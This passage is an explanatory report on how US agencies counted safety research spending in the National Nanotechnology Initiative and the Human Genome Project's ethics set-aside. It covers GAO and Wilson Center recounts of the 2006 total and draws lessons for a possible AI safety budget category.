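# Safety Research Categories in Earlier US Technology Budgets: Nanotechnology, the Human Genome Project and Lessons for AI

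## What is a budget crosscut, and how can it show spending on safety?

A budget crosscut is a table that adds up what many government agencies, each with its own appropriation from Congress, spend on one subject. American officials have compiled crosscuts for subjects as different as nanotechnology and the restoration of the Florida Everglades. If the compilers also break the total down by topic, and one topic is research on the dangers of the technology, a reader can calculate the safety share, which is reported safety spending divided by total spending on the technology.

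Two American programmes have published figures of this kind. Agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) report what they spend on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, meaning research whose main purpose is to understand and address the risks that nanotechnology poses. The agencies behind the Human Genome Project set aside 3 to 5 percent of their genome budgets to study the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. Both are precedents for an AI safety research budget category, but the nanotechnology agencies counted their safety money after deciding how to spend it, while the genome agencies committed their ELSI money in advance.

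### Why someone has to assemble the figure

Federal spending on nanotechnology does not appear in a single appropriation, because Congress appropriates money to agencies rather than to nanotechnology as a field. According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), the chapter on procedure in the President's budget for 2027, Congress provides funds each year for specified purposes, and agencies may use them only for purposes that the law names. The National Science Foundation (NSF), for instance, receives money to support research across the sciences. Some of its grants go to chemists who work on carbon nanotubes, and NSF staff calculate the agency's nanotechnology figure by identifying such grants and adding them up.

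"Spending" can also refer to different stages of the budget process. Members of Congress vote on budget authority, which is an agency's legal authority to take on financial obligations. An obligation is a binding agreement, such as a signed contract, that will lead to a payment now or later. The payment is an outlay. The Congressional Research Service's *Crosscut Budgets in Ecosystem Restoration Initiatives*, a 2011 briefing for members of Congress, compares the appropriation to a credit card's limit, the obligation to signing the receipt, and the outlay to paying the bill.

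Whoever compiles a crosscut has to choose one of these stages and use it for every agency. An agency might receive $30 million for safety grants in one year, sign $20 million of awards before the year ends and pay out $5 million. Any of the three figures could fairly be reported as its safety spending. This ambiguity is a bigger problem when a crosscut covers a dozen agencies that spend their money at different speeds.

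### How officials build the nanotechnology crosscut

The procedure for nanotechnology dates from the budget for fiscal year 2005, which covered October 2004 to September 2005. The description here comes from *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

A budget crosscut starts with a definition. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that puts together the President's budget, sent agencies a definition of nanoscale research. Government documents usually define nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials behave in unusual ways. This definition leaves room for judgement. Semiconductor components, for example, have long been that small, so a broad reading could include a good deal of ordinary chip research.

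The definition comes with a data call, in which OMB asks agencies to report their spending under that definition. For nanotechnology, OMB told agencies that it would work with them to find figures for each program component area (PCA). The PCAs are the subject categories that make up the crosscut's total. In 2006 there were seven. Six covered the discovery, development and deployment of nanotechnology, and the seventh, "societal dimensions", included EHS research.

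Staff at each agency then decide which of their projects count as nanotechnology and which PCA each one belongs to, using category definitions from the interagency Nanoscale Science, Engineering, and Technology subcommittee. GAO found one firm rule, that agencies must not report the same dollar twice. Neither OMB nor the subcommittee had told staff whether or how to divide one project's funding among several categories.

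OMB analysts check the total that an agency reports for each PCA, not the projects inside it. They can see that a total has jumped since last year, but they can't tell that an agency has put a project under the wrong heading unless the project is large enough to make the total look odd.

In the last step, the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy, publishes the figures in a supplement to the President's budget. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget Supplements* lists an edition for every budget year since 2006, and each one also serves as the annual report that Congress required in a 2003 law. The latest, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), gives actual spending for 2024, an estimate for 2025 and the President's request for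 2026.

Timing limits how useful a crosscut's numbers are. The President sent Congress that 2026 request in May 2025, but the supplement came out in April 2026, halfway through the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2011 that a crosscut that arrives very late in the year may be of little use to the people writing appropriations bills. An early crosscut may rely on unsettled figures, because many agencies do not decide the allocations for individual programmes until a month or more after the President submits the budget. Deadlines also make the figures slightly less accurate. For 2006, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had $3.8 million in the published EHS total, but it gave GAO's auditors a figure $470,000 higher because it had left a few projects out of its earlier report.

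### The two programmes

President Clinton launched the NNI in his budget request for fiscal year 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 briefing *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the six original participants were NSF, the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress provided $464 million in the first year. Annual funding rose to $1.9 billion in 2010, fell to about $1.5 billion by 2015, and was $2.25 billion in 2024. The 2026 request is for $1.45 billion, which would bring the total since 2001 to nearly $47 billion. Twenty departments, agencies and commissions now take part.

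The NNI has no research money of its own and cannot tell its member agencies what to study. Each agency develops its nanotechnology budget as part of its overall budget, OMB reviews and revises it, and Congress appropriates the money. The NNI total is calculated only after that. The 2003 law that put part of this arrangement into statute authorised funds for only five agencies. The agencies it left out, including the Department of Defense and NIH, accounted for 46 percent of NNI funding that year.

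The Human Genome Project was smaller and simpler to run. It lasted from 1990 to 2003 and aimed mainly to sequence human DNA. Two agencies, NIH and the Department of Energy, paid the federal share of the American work. According to the Department of Energy's *Budget*, their combined annual funding rose from $86.7 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, for a total of about $3.7 billion. NIH's share grew from about two thirds to 85 percent. The better known figure of $3 billion was a projection, and it covered much more than human sequencing, including studies of disease, research on yeast, worms, flies and mice, new laboratory technology, computational methods, and work on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). James Watson, the first head of the NIH genome programme, announced that some of the money would go to ethics, and each agency then set aside 3 to 5 percent of its yearly genome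 budget for ELSI.

### A label and a commitment

"Three percent for safety" can describe either the nanotechnology programme or the Human Genome Project, but the figure results from a different kind of decision in each. A reporting category is a label that officials attach to spending that agencies have decided on for their own reasons, and the label does not itself move any money. A set-aside is a share of a budget that managers must spend on a stated purpose, whether Congress or the agency itself sets the requirement.

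A reporting category only records safety spending, so that spending can halve from one year to the next without anyone breaking a rule. With a set-aside, safety spending rises and falls with the total budget. In 1990, 3 to 5 percent of the combined genome budget was between $2.6 million and $4.3 million, and by 2003 the same percentages came to between $13 million and $22 million. In principle, ELSI researchers did not have to compete for that increase with people who wanted more sequencing machines.

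A set-aside requires someone who controls the total budget. NIH and the Department of Energy each had a genome programme with its own budget, so the programme's managers could reserve part of it. No one controls total nanotechnology spending, so to reserve 5 percent of the NNI budget, Congress would have to write the same rule for a dozen or so agencies, or each agency would have to commit to it voluntarily. Some environmental and industry groups wanted a more directed, top-down approach to nanotechnology research, but GAO thought in 2008 that this would be hard to reconcile with how the government sets research priorities and funds research.

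A set-aside still requires classification. Managers who must spend 5 percent on ELSI have to decide which projects count as ELSI while also trying to meet that quota.

### How the share can move when the research does not

The safety share is spending on safety research divided by total spending, so it depends on how officials count both. Suppose several agencies together spend $1,000 million a year on a new technology, including $40 million on research into its hazards. The table below shows what happens to the share when officials change how they count but the research stays the same.

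| What the officials count | Safety spending | Total spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only research on hazards | $40m | $1,000m | 4.0% |
| Also a $20m project that uses the technology to clean polluted water | $60m | $1,000m | 6.0% |
| Only research on hazards, but with $600m of older work now counted as part of the technology | $40m | $1,600m | 2.5% |
| Both changes at once | $60m | $1,600m | 3.8% |

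Including the water project raises the numerator, and including the older work raises the denominator. Whether the water project belongs depends on how "safety" is defined, while whether the older work belongs depends on how the technology is defined. Different people often decide these two questions, and someone who wants a particular answer can try to influence either decision. The last row is perhaps the hardest for an outside reader to interpret. Both counts have changed a great deal, but the share is close to where it started, so someone glancing at the series would think nothing had happened.

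Changes of this sort have occurred in nanotechnology, at least in the total used to calculate the safety share. NASA's figures in the 2026 supplement include work by its science directorate that it did not report in earlier years. In 2009 the economic stimulus law added $511 million to a regular total of $1.7 billion, but the initiative's published graph of funding over time leaves the stimulus money out. If none of the extra money went to safety, including it would cut that year's safety share by nearly a quarter. The same graph omits $2.9 billion of supplemental investments in 2020 by the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a health agency. That is more than the whole initiative spent in 2024. There may be good reasons for each of these choices, but a safety share is hard to interpret without knowing which spending the total includes.

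The genome figure also depends on what it is measured against, though to a lesser degree. The 3 to 5 percent for ethics was a share of total spending in the two genome programmes, and human sequencing was only a small fraction of that total. Ethics spending would be several times larger as a share of sequencing alone.

### Who wants a safety share

Congressional committees are the most obvious users of a crosscut. They supervise work that a dozen agencies carry out under different appropriations, and a crosscut lets them see in one place who is doing what. In 2006, agencies reported $37.7 million of EHS research out of about $1.3 billion for nanotechnology, or 3 percent. The breakdown by agency is more informative than the average. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health spent all of its nanotechnology money on EHS research, and the Environmental Protection Agency spent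 82 percent. NSF spent only 6 percent, but its budget was so much larger that it accounted for more than half of the EHS total.

Safety's share of the budget can also be compared over time, whereas its dollar figure may rise only because the whole programme is growing. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) shows that reported EHS funding rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. Total NNI funding grew by about two fifths over those years, so the share for safety research increased, to about 5 percent. GAO also found reporting problems that made it doubt the quality of the figures. Such comparisons are valid only if the categories stay the same, and the seven PCAs of 2006 had become five by the 2026 supplement.

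A crosscut also gives a number to people who want to argue that the government spends too little on safety. Some environmental and other non-governmental organisations argued that Washington was promoting nanotechnology without investing enough in research on its harms. For that argument, "3 percent" is far more useful than a list of the 119 projects that the five main agencies had labelled as EHS research in 2006. It is also easier for a committee member to ask an agency head why the figure is 3 and not 10 than to ask whether the agency has studied the right hazards. But the argument then tends to become one about money. Crosscuts often carry no information about results, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in its 2011 briefing, so a rising share is evidence that agencies report more effort on safety, but it doesn't show that anyone is safer.

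## How did the nanotechnology initiative come to report safety research separately?

For its first four years, the National Nanotechnology Initiative had no separate figure for research on the risks of nanotechnology. Agencies agreed to publish one in fiscal year 2005. By then Congress had asked for spending by category, and scientists, companies and environmental groups had begun to worry about what very small particles might do inside the body. Safety research became a full category in December 2007, but none of these steps set aside money for it.

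### The grand challenges, 2001 to 2004

From 2001 to 2004, officials sorted nanotechnology research into nine "grand challenges" that the NNI's planners had set out in a 2000 strategic plan. GAO describes them as areas of research on applications that might bring large economic or social benefits. They included electronics, health care, energy conversion and storage, tiny craft and robots, and the detection of chemical, biological, radiological and explosive threats. The planners hoped for materials ten times stronger than steel and far lighter, and for ways to detect tumours only a few cells in size. One of the nine was "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement".

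The challenges in this scheme described things that researchers hoped to build or do with nanotechnology. A chemist's work on a membrane to filter polluted water fit easily, but a toxicologist's study of whether particles from that membrane would harm fish had no obvious place.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also began with applications research, which uses a technology to solve some other problem. The House Committee on Science's *Research on Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology* (2006), the record of a hearing that September, describes how EPA began to move in fiscal 2003 towards implications research, which studies the risks that the technology itself creates. In 2004 and 2005, EPA staff increasingly designed their calls for proposals around questions that the agency's regulators would have to decide. So at least one agency had turned to safety research before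 there was a separate figure for it.

### What Congress asked for in 2003

A new scheme replaced the grand challenges after the U.S. Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). Congress told the National Science and Technology Council to establish program component areas, set priorities and technical goals for each, and report every year on each agency's spending by area. It let the Council decide what the areas should be.

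Congress also required the programme to consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" as nanotechnology developed, including its use to create "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The annual report had to show the combined spending on all these activities. This was close to requiring a safety figure, but the paragraph did not name health or safety, and it grouped environmental research with ethics, law and public discussion.

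Under the same paragraph, officials were to integrate research on these concerns into ordinary nanotechnology research as far as possible, which makes a separate total harder to report. Research may well be better when a toxicologist works in a materials laboratory on the materials her colleagues are inventing, but then it is less clear which part of the laboratory's grant paid for safety.

Congress reserved no share of the money for any of this, although the same law reserved $25 million a year of the Department of Energy's authorised funds for research consortia, including at least $10 million for one or more of them. An authorisation is permission in principle, and an agency still needs an appropriation before it can spend. For 2005, Congress authorised $5.5 million for EPA and $385 million for NSF. The Act left out some agencies, including NIH and the National Institute for Occupational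 Safety and Health (NIOSH), which in 2006 would report the second and third largest amounts of safety research.

### Seven areas, with safety inside the last

The component areas appeared in a strategic plan in December 2004. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Strategic Plan* (2004), a web page about how officials prepared the plan, they drew on 17 workshops held over three years and a larger meeting in September 2004. The National Science and Technology Council gave the planned spending for each area in its supplement to the 2007 budget:

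| Program component area | Planned for 2007 |
|---|---|
| Fundamental phenomena and processes | $401m |
| Nanomaterials | $250m |
| Devices and systems | $263m |
| Instruments, measurement and standards | $77m |
| Manufacturing | $41m |
| Major facilities and equipment | $164m |
| Societal dimensions | $82m |

Most of these areas describe a kind of research, whereas many of the grand challenges described a use for it. "Societal dimensions" roughly matched the concerns Congress had listed in 2003. It had two parts, one for EHS research and one for education and for ethical, legal and other social questions. EHS research received about $44 million of the $82 million. Counting the whole area as safety research would give a safety share of 6.4 percent, but the share for EHS research was 3.4 percent.

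The two parts became separate lines in the budget tables because concern about the risks was growing, according to GAO. Early studies had suggested that buckyballs, cages of 60 carbon atoms, might accumulate in fish tissue, and that several kinds of nanoparticle damage cells. In June 2005 the American Chemistry Council, an industry body, and the campaign group Environmental Defense jointly asked for a significant increase in government research on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology. Companies had a commercial reason to want this research, because either real hazards or unfounded public fears could destroy the market for their products.

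Sources give different dates for the start of separate reporting. GAO says that the agencies and the subcommittee that coordinates the NNI agreed to it in fiscal 2005, while the NNI refers to budget practice "since 2006". Both are probably right, because the supplement to the 2006 budget, the first to use the new areas, came out in March 2005, in the middle of fiscal 2005.

Separate reporting met only part of the demand for information. At a House hearing in November 2005, according to Representative Bart Gordon, some outside witnesses were frustrated that they could not tell exactly what safety research the NNI was supporting. The published table gave a total for each agency, but the supplement did not list spending on particular projects. The Council also warned in the 2007 supplement that agencies were "still adjusting" to the new areas and that it had only two years of data for judging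 trends.

### The primary-purpose rule

Officials needed a definition to decide which projects belonged in the safety total. The coordinating subcommittee defined EHS research as work whose "primary purpose is to understand and address potential risks" that nanotechnology poses to health or the environment. Under this primary-purpose rule, a project's main aim determines whether it counts as safety research, regardless of whether its results turn out to be useful for safety.

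The rule also depends on where the risk comes from. A project to design better ventilation for a factory that makes nanoparticles counts, because the nanoparticles are the hazard. A project to build a nanotechnology sensor that detects toxic gas in a mine does not count, even though it also protects workers, because the gas would be there without the nanotechnology.

The examples below are all types of project that GAO describes.

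| Project | Main aim | Is it EHS research? |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the size of inhaled nanoparticles affects how toxic they are | Understand a risk of nanotechnology | Yes |
| Use nanoparticles to deliver drugs, and learn on the way whether they build up in tissue | Develop a treatment | No, agencies report it under areas such as devices and systems |
| Measure the size, shape and composition of nanomaterials | Improve measurement | No, it belongs under instruments, measurement and standards |
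| Use nanotechnology to filter polluted water | Clean up the environment | No, and no other area plainly covers it |

The main drawback of the rule is that the safety total includes none of the money for the drug and measurement projects, even though both produce information that safety researchers need. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) complained to GAO that it did much more research that made safety studies possible than it could report as EHS research. But a looser rule would probably be worse. If any project with some bearing on safety could count, NIH could label much of its work on nanotechnology medicines as safety research, and the total would be a poor measure of how hard the government was looking for hazards.

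Each agency applied the definition itself, and the staff of the House Committee on Science noted that agencies could do so differently. NSF seems to have read it broadly. Its director, Arden Bement, told the committee that about 7 percent of NSF's nanotechnology budget, or $25.7 million in the 2007 request, went to projects mainly about the environmental, health and safety "implications and applications" of nanomaterials. The primary-purpose rule should have excluded applications from that figure.

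### Where the clean-up projects went

NSF had a practical reason to count some environmental applications as safety research. When officials replaced the grand challenges with the component areas, they removed the category for environmental improvement and created one for environmental risk. Some grants awarded under the old scheme ran on into the new one, and programme managers still had to report the money somewhere. According to GAO, managers at NSF and NIOSH said they put research on cleaning up pollution or detecting hazards under EHS because they had no closer category. GAO's auditors reviewed the 2006 projects and found that this had inflated the safety total.

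Health care, energy and electronics had also been grand challenges, and none of them became a component area. NIH, however, reported its drug delivery research under areas such as devices and systems, and it is not obvious why NSF could not have reported a water filter under nanomaterials in the same way. The names of the areas may explain the difference. No component area had "health care" or "energy" in its title, so managers had to classify a medical project by the kind of research it involved, but it would have been natural to put a project to clean up a polluted river under the heading that began with "environmental".

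### Who reported safety research in 2006

In fiscal 2006, 13 agencies spent money on nanotechnology research, and eight of them reported some environmental, health, and safety (EHS) research. Five agencies accounted for 96 percent of the $37.7 million EHS total.

| Agency | EHS research | Share of the EHS total | Share of the agency's own nanotechnology funds | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $21.0m | 56% | 6% | 66 |
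| NIH | $5.2m | 14% | about 3% | 18 |
| NIOSH | $3.8m | 10% | 100% | 23 |
| EPA | $3.7m | 10% | 82% | 10 |
| NIST | $2.4m | 6% | 3% | 2 |
| Three other agencies | $1.6m | 4% | not available | not available |

These figures come from GAO, except for NIH's share of its own funds. That share is NIH's EHS figure divided by $192 million, the total for all NIH nanotechnology research in 2006 in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Funding*, a web page of budget tables.

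The research each agency reported largely followed from its mission. NIOSH exists to prevent injury and illness at work, so all its nanotechnology projects were about workers, such as studies measuring their exposure to nanomaterials. EPA studied whether manufactured nanomaterials are toxic to cells, how they spread and change in the environment, and whether they build up in animals. NIH mainly sought new medical treatments. NIST develops methods of measurement, and most of its money went into fundamental research, devices and instruments. NSF supports science in general and put 41 percent of its nanotechnology funds into fundamental phenomena and processes.

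NSF's broad mission also affected which safety questions researchers studied. In 2005 the House Committee on Science noted that most of NSF's safety money went to projects proposed in response to general calls for nanotechnology research. Reviewers chose them for their quality and potential impact, without considering what regulators at EPA or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed to know. This is a sensible way to fund basic science, but it meant that the largest part of the government's safety research followed academic scientists' interests, while the agencies with a legal duty to protect people controlled much smaller sums.

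NSF's size also made the total sensitive to how its staff classified research. Its nanotechnology budget was $360 million, so classifying one more percentage point as safety research would have raised the total by $3.6 million, almost as much as EPA spent on safety that year.

The Departments of Defense and Energy accounted for about $655 million of nanotechnology research in 2006, nearly half of the NNI. Even if they had done all the safety research outside the five main agencies, it would have made up only a quarter of one percent of their nanotechnology spending. This explains much of why the safety share for the whole initiative was only 2.8 percent. If the Defense Department had doubled its nanotechnology research that year, the share would have dropped to 2.1 percent without any agency cutting safety research.

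### What the working group could and could not do

The NNI could not correct this imbalance because it could not direct its members' research. It did have a committee, the Nanotechnology Environmental and Health Implications (NEHI) working group. The group began in late 2003 as informal meetings of officials from research and regulatory agencies, and it received a formal charter in 2005. By early 2008 it had members from 16 agencies.

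The group's job was to exchange information, identify and rank research needs, and help agencies coordinate. Norris Alderson, an FDA official who chaired it, told the House committee in 2006 that it would serve "only in an advisory capacity" when agencies set their research priorities. It could not order an agency to do a study or ensure that anyone funded one.

Within those limits, the group encouraged regulatory agencies to publish statements on how they were dealing with nanotechnology. FDA, NIST and a laboratory at the National Cancer Institute agreed to work together on measuring the properties of nanomaterials for cancer treatment, and an FDA official told GAO that this agreement came about mainly through the group. The group was most useful to regulators without nanotechnology research budgets, such as FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, because they could hear about other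 agencies' projects early enough to influence them. All the officials GAO interviewed were satisfied with the group, though they worked for its member agencies and may have been less critical than outsiders.

The group was much slower to set priorities. Officials had promised Congress a document by the spring of 2006 that would identify and rank research needs. The document reached Gordon at 6 p.m. the day before the September hearing, and it listed 75 needs without ranking them. He called it "a very juvenile piece of work". The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, was more polite but also said that coordination was "clearly" inadequate. In August 2007 the group cut the list to five needs in each of five fields, and it planned to publish a full strategy in early 2008.

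GAO compared the 2007 priorities with the projects under way in 2006. Of the 25 projects on nanomaterials and the environment, three addressed the need that the group ranked first, and 11 addressed the one it ranked fourth. The agencies chose these projects before the ranking existed, but the comparison gives a fair idea of how safety projects are distributed across needs when each agency picks its own.

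In July 2006 Andrew Maynard, the senior scientist on a nanotechnology project at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, proposed a stronger oversight group. It would have authority to set a research agenda and make sure that the agencies doing the most urgent work had enough money. He also wanted to shift safety funding towards agencies with a clear responsibility for risk, such as EPA and NIOSH. Some other groups went further and suggested that the NNI should have its own budget and be able to move safety money between agencies.

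GAO objected to central control because research money sits in the separate budgets of more than 20 agencies. Most of the officials it interviewed also preferred the existing arrangement, in which each agency contributed its own expertise. NIH, for example, had done much to shape the priorities on human health, and NIST had done the same for measurement. This is a reasonable defence of how the group chose its priorities, but it doesn't address Maynard's other worry, that nobody had to fund them.

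### A category of its own, December 2007

In December 2007 the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) published a new strategic plan, which divided "societal dimensions" into two program component areas, "environment, health, and safety" and "education and societal dimensions". *NNI Strategic Plan*, the initiative's web page about the plan, says that the change would help officials understand and manage the investment and that it matched the way agencies already reported their budgets.

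The new safety area first appeared in the budget tables for 2009, as a component area like nanomaterials or manufacturing. Agencies had already reported safety spending separately for several years, and the change gave no official any new power over the money. The new plan also included examples of promising applications of nanotechnology, but these cut across the component areas and were not a separate category. Agencies still had no area for research that uses nanotechnology to detect or clean up pollution.

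## How much of the 2006 nanotechnology safety total was research on risk?

Agencies reported $37.7 million of EHS research for fiscal 2006, but some of it did not meet the primary-purpose rule. The amount that did was probably between $20 million and $31 million.

The lower figure comes from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts launched in 2005. The upper figure is the reported total minus some projects that GAO auditors rejected. Two other figures circulated in early 2008. The Project told Congress that only $13 million had gone to highly relevant research, and the government published a total of $68 million. The people who made these estimates disagreed about what safety research is, counted different lists of projects, and did not always count the same years of a grant.

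### The Project's first count

Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology: A Research Strategy for Addressing Risk*, reports that officials first estimated that agencies spent $100 million a year on research related to the risks of nanotechnology. Critics objected that this included work with no obvious bearing on risk. In 2005 the officials applied stricter criteria and published planned spending of $38.5 million for fiscal 2006, but they did not say which projects it covered.

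Andrew Maynard, the Project's chief science adviser, and his colleagues therefore built their own inventory from what the funding agencies had made available. They labeled a project "highly relevant" if it focused specifically on the health or environmental risks of engineered nanomaterials. The broader "relevant" label also covered projects with a much looser connection to those risks, including work on applications and studies of particles produced unintentionally, such as those in welding fumes.

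| Agency | Government's figure, fiscal 2006 plan | Project's count for 2005, all relevant research | Project's count for 2005, highly relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $24.0m | $19.0m | $2.5m |
| EPA | $4.0m | $2.6m | $2.3m |
| NIOSH | $3.1m | $3.1m | $1.9m |
| NIH | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Department of Justice | $1.5m | $0 | $0 |
| Four others | $2.9m | $2.9m | $1.1m |
| Total | $38.5m | $30.6m | $10.8m |

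The government's total was much closer to the Project's total for all relevant research than to its total for highly relevant research, although officials had described the government's total as research mainly about risk. NSF accounted for $21.5 million of the $27.7 million difference between the government's total and the Project's highly relevant total. The other agencies had reported $14.5 million, and the Project classed more than half of that as highly relevant.

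Maynard acknowledged that the inventory was incomplete because several agencies had not been forthcoming. The Project had to rely on a single toxicology programme for NIH, and for NIOSH it multiplied a total by the percentage of projects that fitted. It counted calendar 2005, while the government's fiscal year ran from October 2005 to September 2006. He also noticed that EPA's figure included grants covering three years, whereas the Project counted only research active in one year. He thought the gap was too large to be explained by the different periods or the missing information, and for NSF he was probably right.

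The list of individual projects also let the Project's staff see what the research was about, which they could not have learned from a total of $38.5 million or $10.8 million. They found 24 projects on how engineered nanomaterials affect the lungs and none on the stomach and intestines, although companies were already selling foods and supplements advertised as nanotechnology.

Earlier funding had also leaned towards applications. Dunphy Guzman (2006), in *Environmental risks of nanotechnology*, found that federal funding for environmental nanotechnology from 2000 to 2004 was limited and went more to beneficial uses than to studying hazards.

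### Four grades of relevance

In February 2008 the NNI published a strategy for safety research that listed 246 projects from fiscal 2006. The list did not give each project's budget or show how closely it related to risk. Maynard and his colleagues read the published abstracts, sorted the projects into four grades and looked up the budgets in public sources. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (Maynard 2008), his testimony to a House committee that April, defines the grades and gives the full list.

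| Grade | What the research is for | A project he put in this grade |
|---|---|---|
| High | Specifically and explicitly the health, environmental or safety implications of nanotechnology, or a programme where most of the work is of this kind | How quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, move through the bodies of rats |
| Substantial | Applications or basic science, with substantial and explicit relevance to the implications | Using nanoparticles to deliver drugs to solid tumours |
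| Some | Applications or basic science, with some relevance to the implications | A nanoparticle sensor for blood sugar |
| Marginal | Basic science or applications that inform the subject slightly | A national laboratory for research with strong magnetic fields |

He found 62 highly relevant projects, with an estimated $12.8 million of funding in 2006. Adding the projects graded substantially relevant brought the total to $28.9 million. Most of the 246 projects fell into the two lower grades.

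The $12.8 million covers only projects on the government's list. The Project's own, larger inventory included $20.4 million of highly relevant research, and $37.8 million in the top two grades combined. Maynard suggested that officials had missed some of the relevant work. He was therefore accusing the government of both listing a great deal of research with little bearing on risk and leaving out $7.6 million of highly relevant research.

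The grades depend on judgement as much as the agencies' classifications did. Maynard included projects that apply to nanoparticles from any source, and the second most expensive top-grade project for which he gave a cost is a $948,159 programme on asthma. The top grade also contains two NSF studies of regulation and oversight, together costing about $655,000, which an agency could reasonably have reported under ethical, legal and social questions.

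The Project's statements also varied. In *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008), which the Project issued when the strategy came out, its director, David Rejeski, said that 40 percent of the listed projects were highly relevant. Maynard's 62 projects are 25 percent of the list. Maynard's annex has 103 projects, or 42 percent, in the top two grades, so Rejeski may have been using a looser standard or an early version of the count.

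### GAO's audit of 119 projects

GAO began its audit in June 2007, before the strategy appeared, and used a different list of projects. It asked the five agencies that accounted for 96 percent of the EHS total which projects they had counted, and they listed 119, totaling $37 million. The dollar amounts closely matched the published figures, so the agencies had not made large addition errors.

The auditors then read abstracts and grant applications and judged whether each project was mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. When they doubted a project, they discussed it with the agency and changed their minds if it gave them good evidence. They rejected 22 projects worth $6.5 million. GAO puts this at "about 20 percent" of the total in its summary and 18 percent in the body of its report.

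NSF had reported 20 of the 22 rejected projects, worth $6.4 million. Several aimed to use nanotechnology in better filters for water or gas, and others aimed to clean up polluted soil. The remaining two came from NIOSH, cost about $0.1 million, and included work on sensors that use nanotechnology to detect toxic gas in a workplace. The auditors rejected no projects from EPA, NIH or NIST. They rejected 30 percent of the money reported by NSF and less than 1 percent of the money reported by the other four agencies.

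GAO's main explanation was that the change of categories in fiscal 2005 had left clean-up and detection projects without an obvious heading. Its second was a lack of guidance on apportioning, or dividing one project's money among categories, but this mattered mostly at NSF. NSF supported 16 large university centres for nanoscale research, many of which did some work on risk, and counted part of their funding as EHS research. None of the other four agencies apportioned project funding.

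In its audit, GAO checked whether the projects in the total belonged there. It also described some relevant research outside the total but did not estimate the funding for it, so its correction could only lower the figure.

### Why the auditors accepted more than the Project did

GAO accepted $30.5 million at the five agencies as research mainly about risk, and Maynard found $12.8 million of such research on the strategy's list across the whole government. The annex to Maynard's testimony names each project and usually gives its annual funding, so readers can compare the two counts agency by agency.

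| Agency | Agency's own figure | What GAO accepted | What Maynard graded as highly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 66 projects, $21.1m | 46 projects, $14.7m | 12 projects, $1.6m |
| NIH | 18 projects, $5.6m | 18 projects, $5.6m | 12 projects, $1.8m |
| NIOSH | 23 projects, $4.3m | 21 projects, $4.2m | 21 projects, $4.9m |
| EPA | 10 projects, $3.6m | 10 projects, $3.6m | 10 projects, $1.3m |
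| NIST | 2 projects, $2.4m | 2 projects, $2.4m | 4 projects, no amounts |

The last column adds up the amounts printed in the annex. Maynard listed 69 projects under the top grade, including some that had no funding in 2006 or did not concern engineered nanomaterials, and he gave no amount for 16 of them. The printed amounts total about $11 million, so he presumably had estimates for some of the rest.

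The two counts nearly match for NIOSH. For EPA, they match on the number of projects, but the dollar totals differ by a factor of almost three. Maynard had mentioned the likely reason in 2006. EPA's grants often ran for three years, and GAO used data on obligations, which record a grant's full value when an agency signs it, while Maynard estimated one year's worth.

Counting one year of only the newly signed grants understates an agency's annual spending. Suppose an agency signs ten grants every year, each worth $360,000 over three years. It commits $3.6 million a year and, once the programme is running steadily, also spends $3.6 million a year, because 30 grants are under way at $120,000 each. Counting one year of just the ten new grants gives $1.2 million. If the strategy listed mainly projects newly funded in 2006, Maynard's estimate for grant-giving agencies would be too low for this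 reason alone. That may be part of why his fuller inventory produced a higher total.

Accounting cannot explain the gap at NSF, where GAO accepted 46 projects and Maynard's top grade includes 12. GAO and Maynard seem to have disagreed about basic research. Of the 46 projects, 20 concerned nanomaterials in the environment, including nine on what determines how the materials travel. Another eight developed ways to measure or characterise nanomaterials. Maynard's definitions exclude general work on instruments from the top grade, and also exclude research on biological mechanisms unless its purpose is to answer a question about harm.

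NSF took a different view, and its figure openly covered applications as well as implications. Its director, Bement (2006), had already argued in *Fundamental Nanotechnology Research* that regulators would eventually base their decisions on basic knowledge about how the materials behave, and that NSF's job was to produce that knowledge and train the people who would use it. NSF did not fund clinical testing or late-stage product development.

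His examples varied widely. One project was working out risk scenarios for the whole life of three kinds of nanoparticle that factories already made by the ton, and another tested carbon nanotubes on human cells. Both are plainly research on risk. He also listed ceramic membranes that filter nanoparticles out of factory water, which fit the primary-purpose rule because the nanoparticles are the hazard. But the list also included a solvent-free way to separate clumped nanoparticles, which would make manufacturing cleaner without showing whether the particles were dangerous, and an instrument for studying the particles around which cloud droplets form.

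The university centres were another source of disagreement. Bement named four that worked on safety, at Rice, Northeastern, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Maynard graded two of them as substantially relevant and two as having some relevance. Their combined funding was about $6.9 million a year, and none of it entered his highly relevant total, because he graded each centre as a whole. NSF instead counted a share of each centre's funding. That is better in principle, since a centre that spends a fifth of its money on toxicity is doing some safety research, but it only works if the shares are accurate, and outside readers had no way to check them.

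### What the $68 million included

The government's larger figure, published in the same strategy as the list of 246 projects, was 80 percent higher than the $37.7 million that agencies had reported for the same year. The $37.7 million was supposed to cover only projects mainly about risk, whereas the strategy's list also included research that might help someone studying risk.

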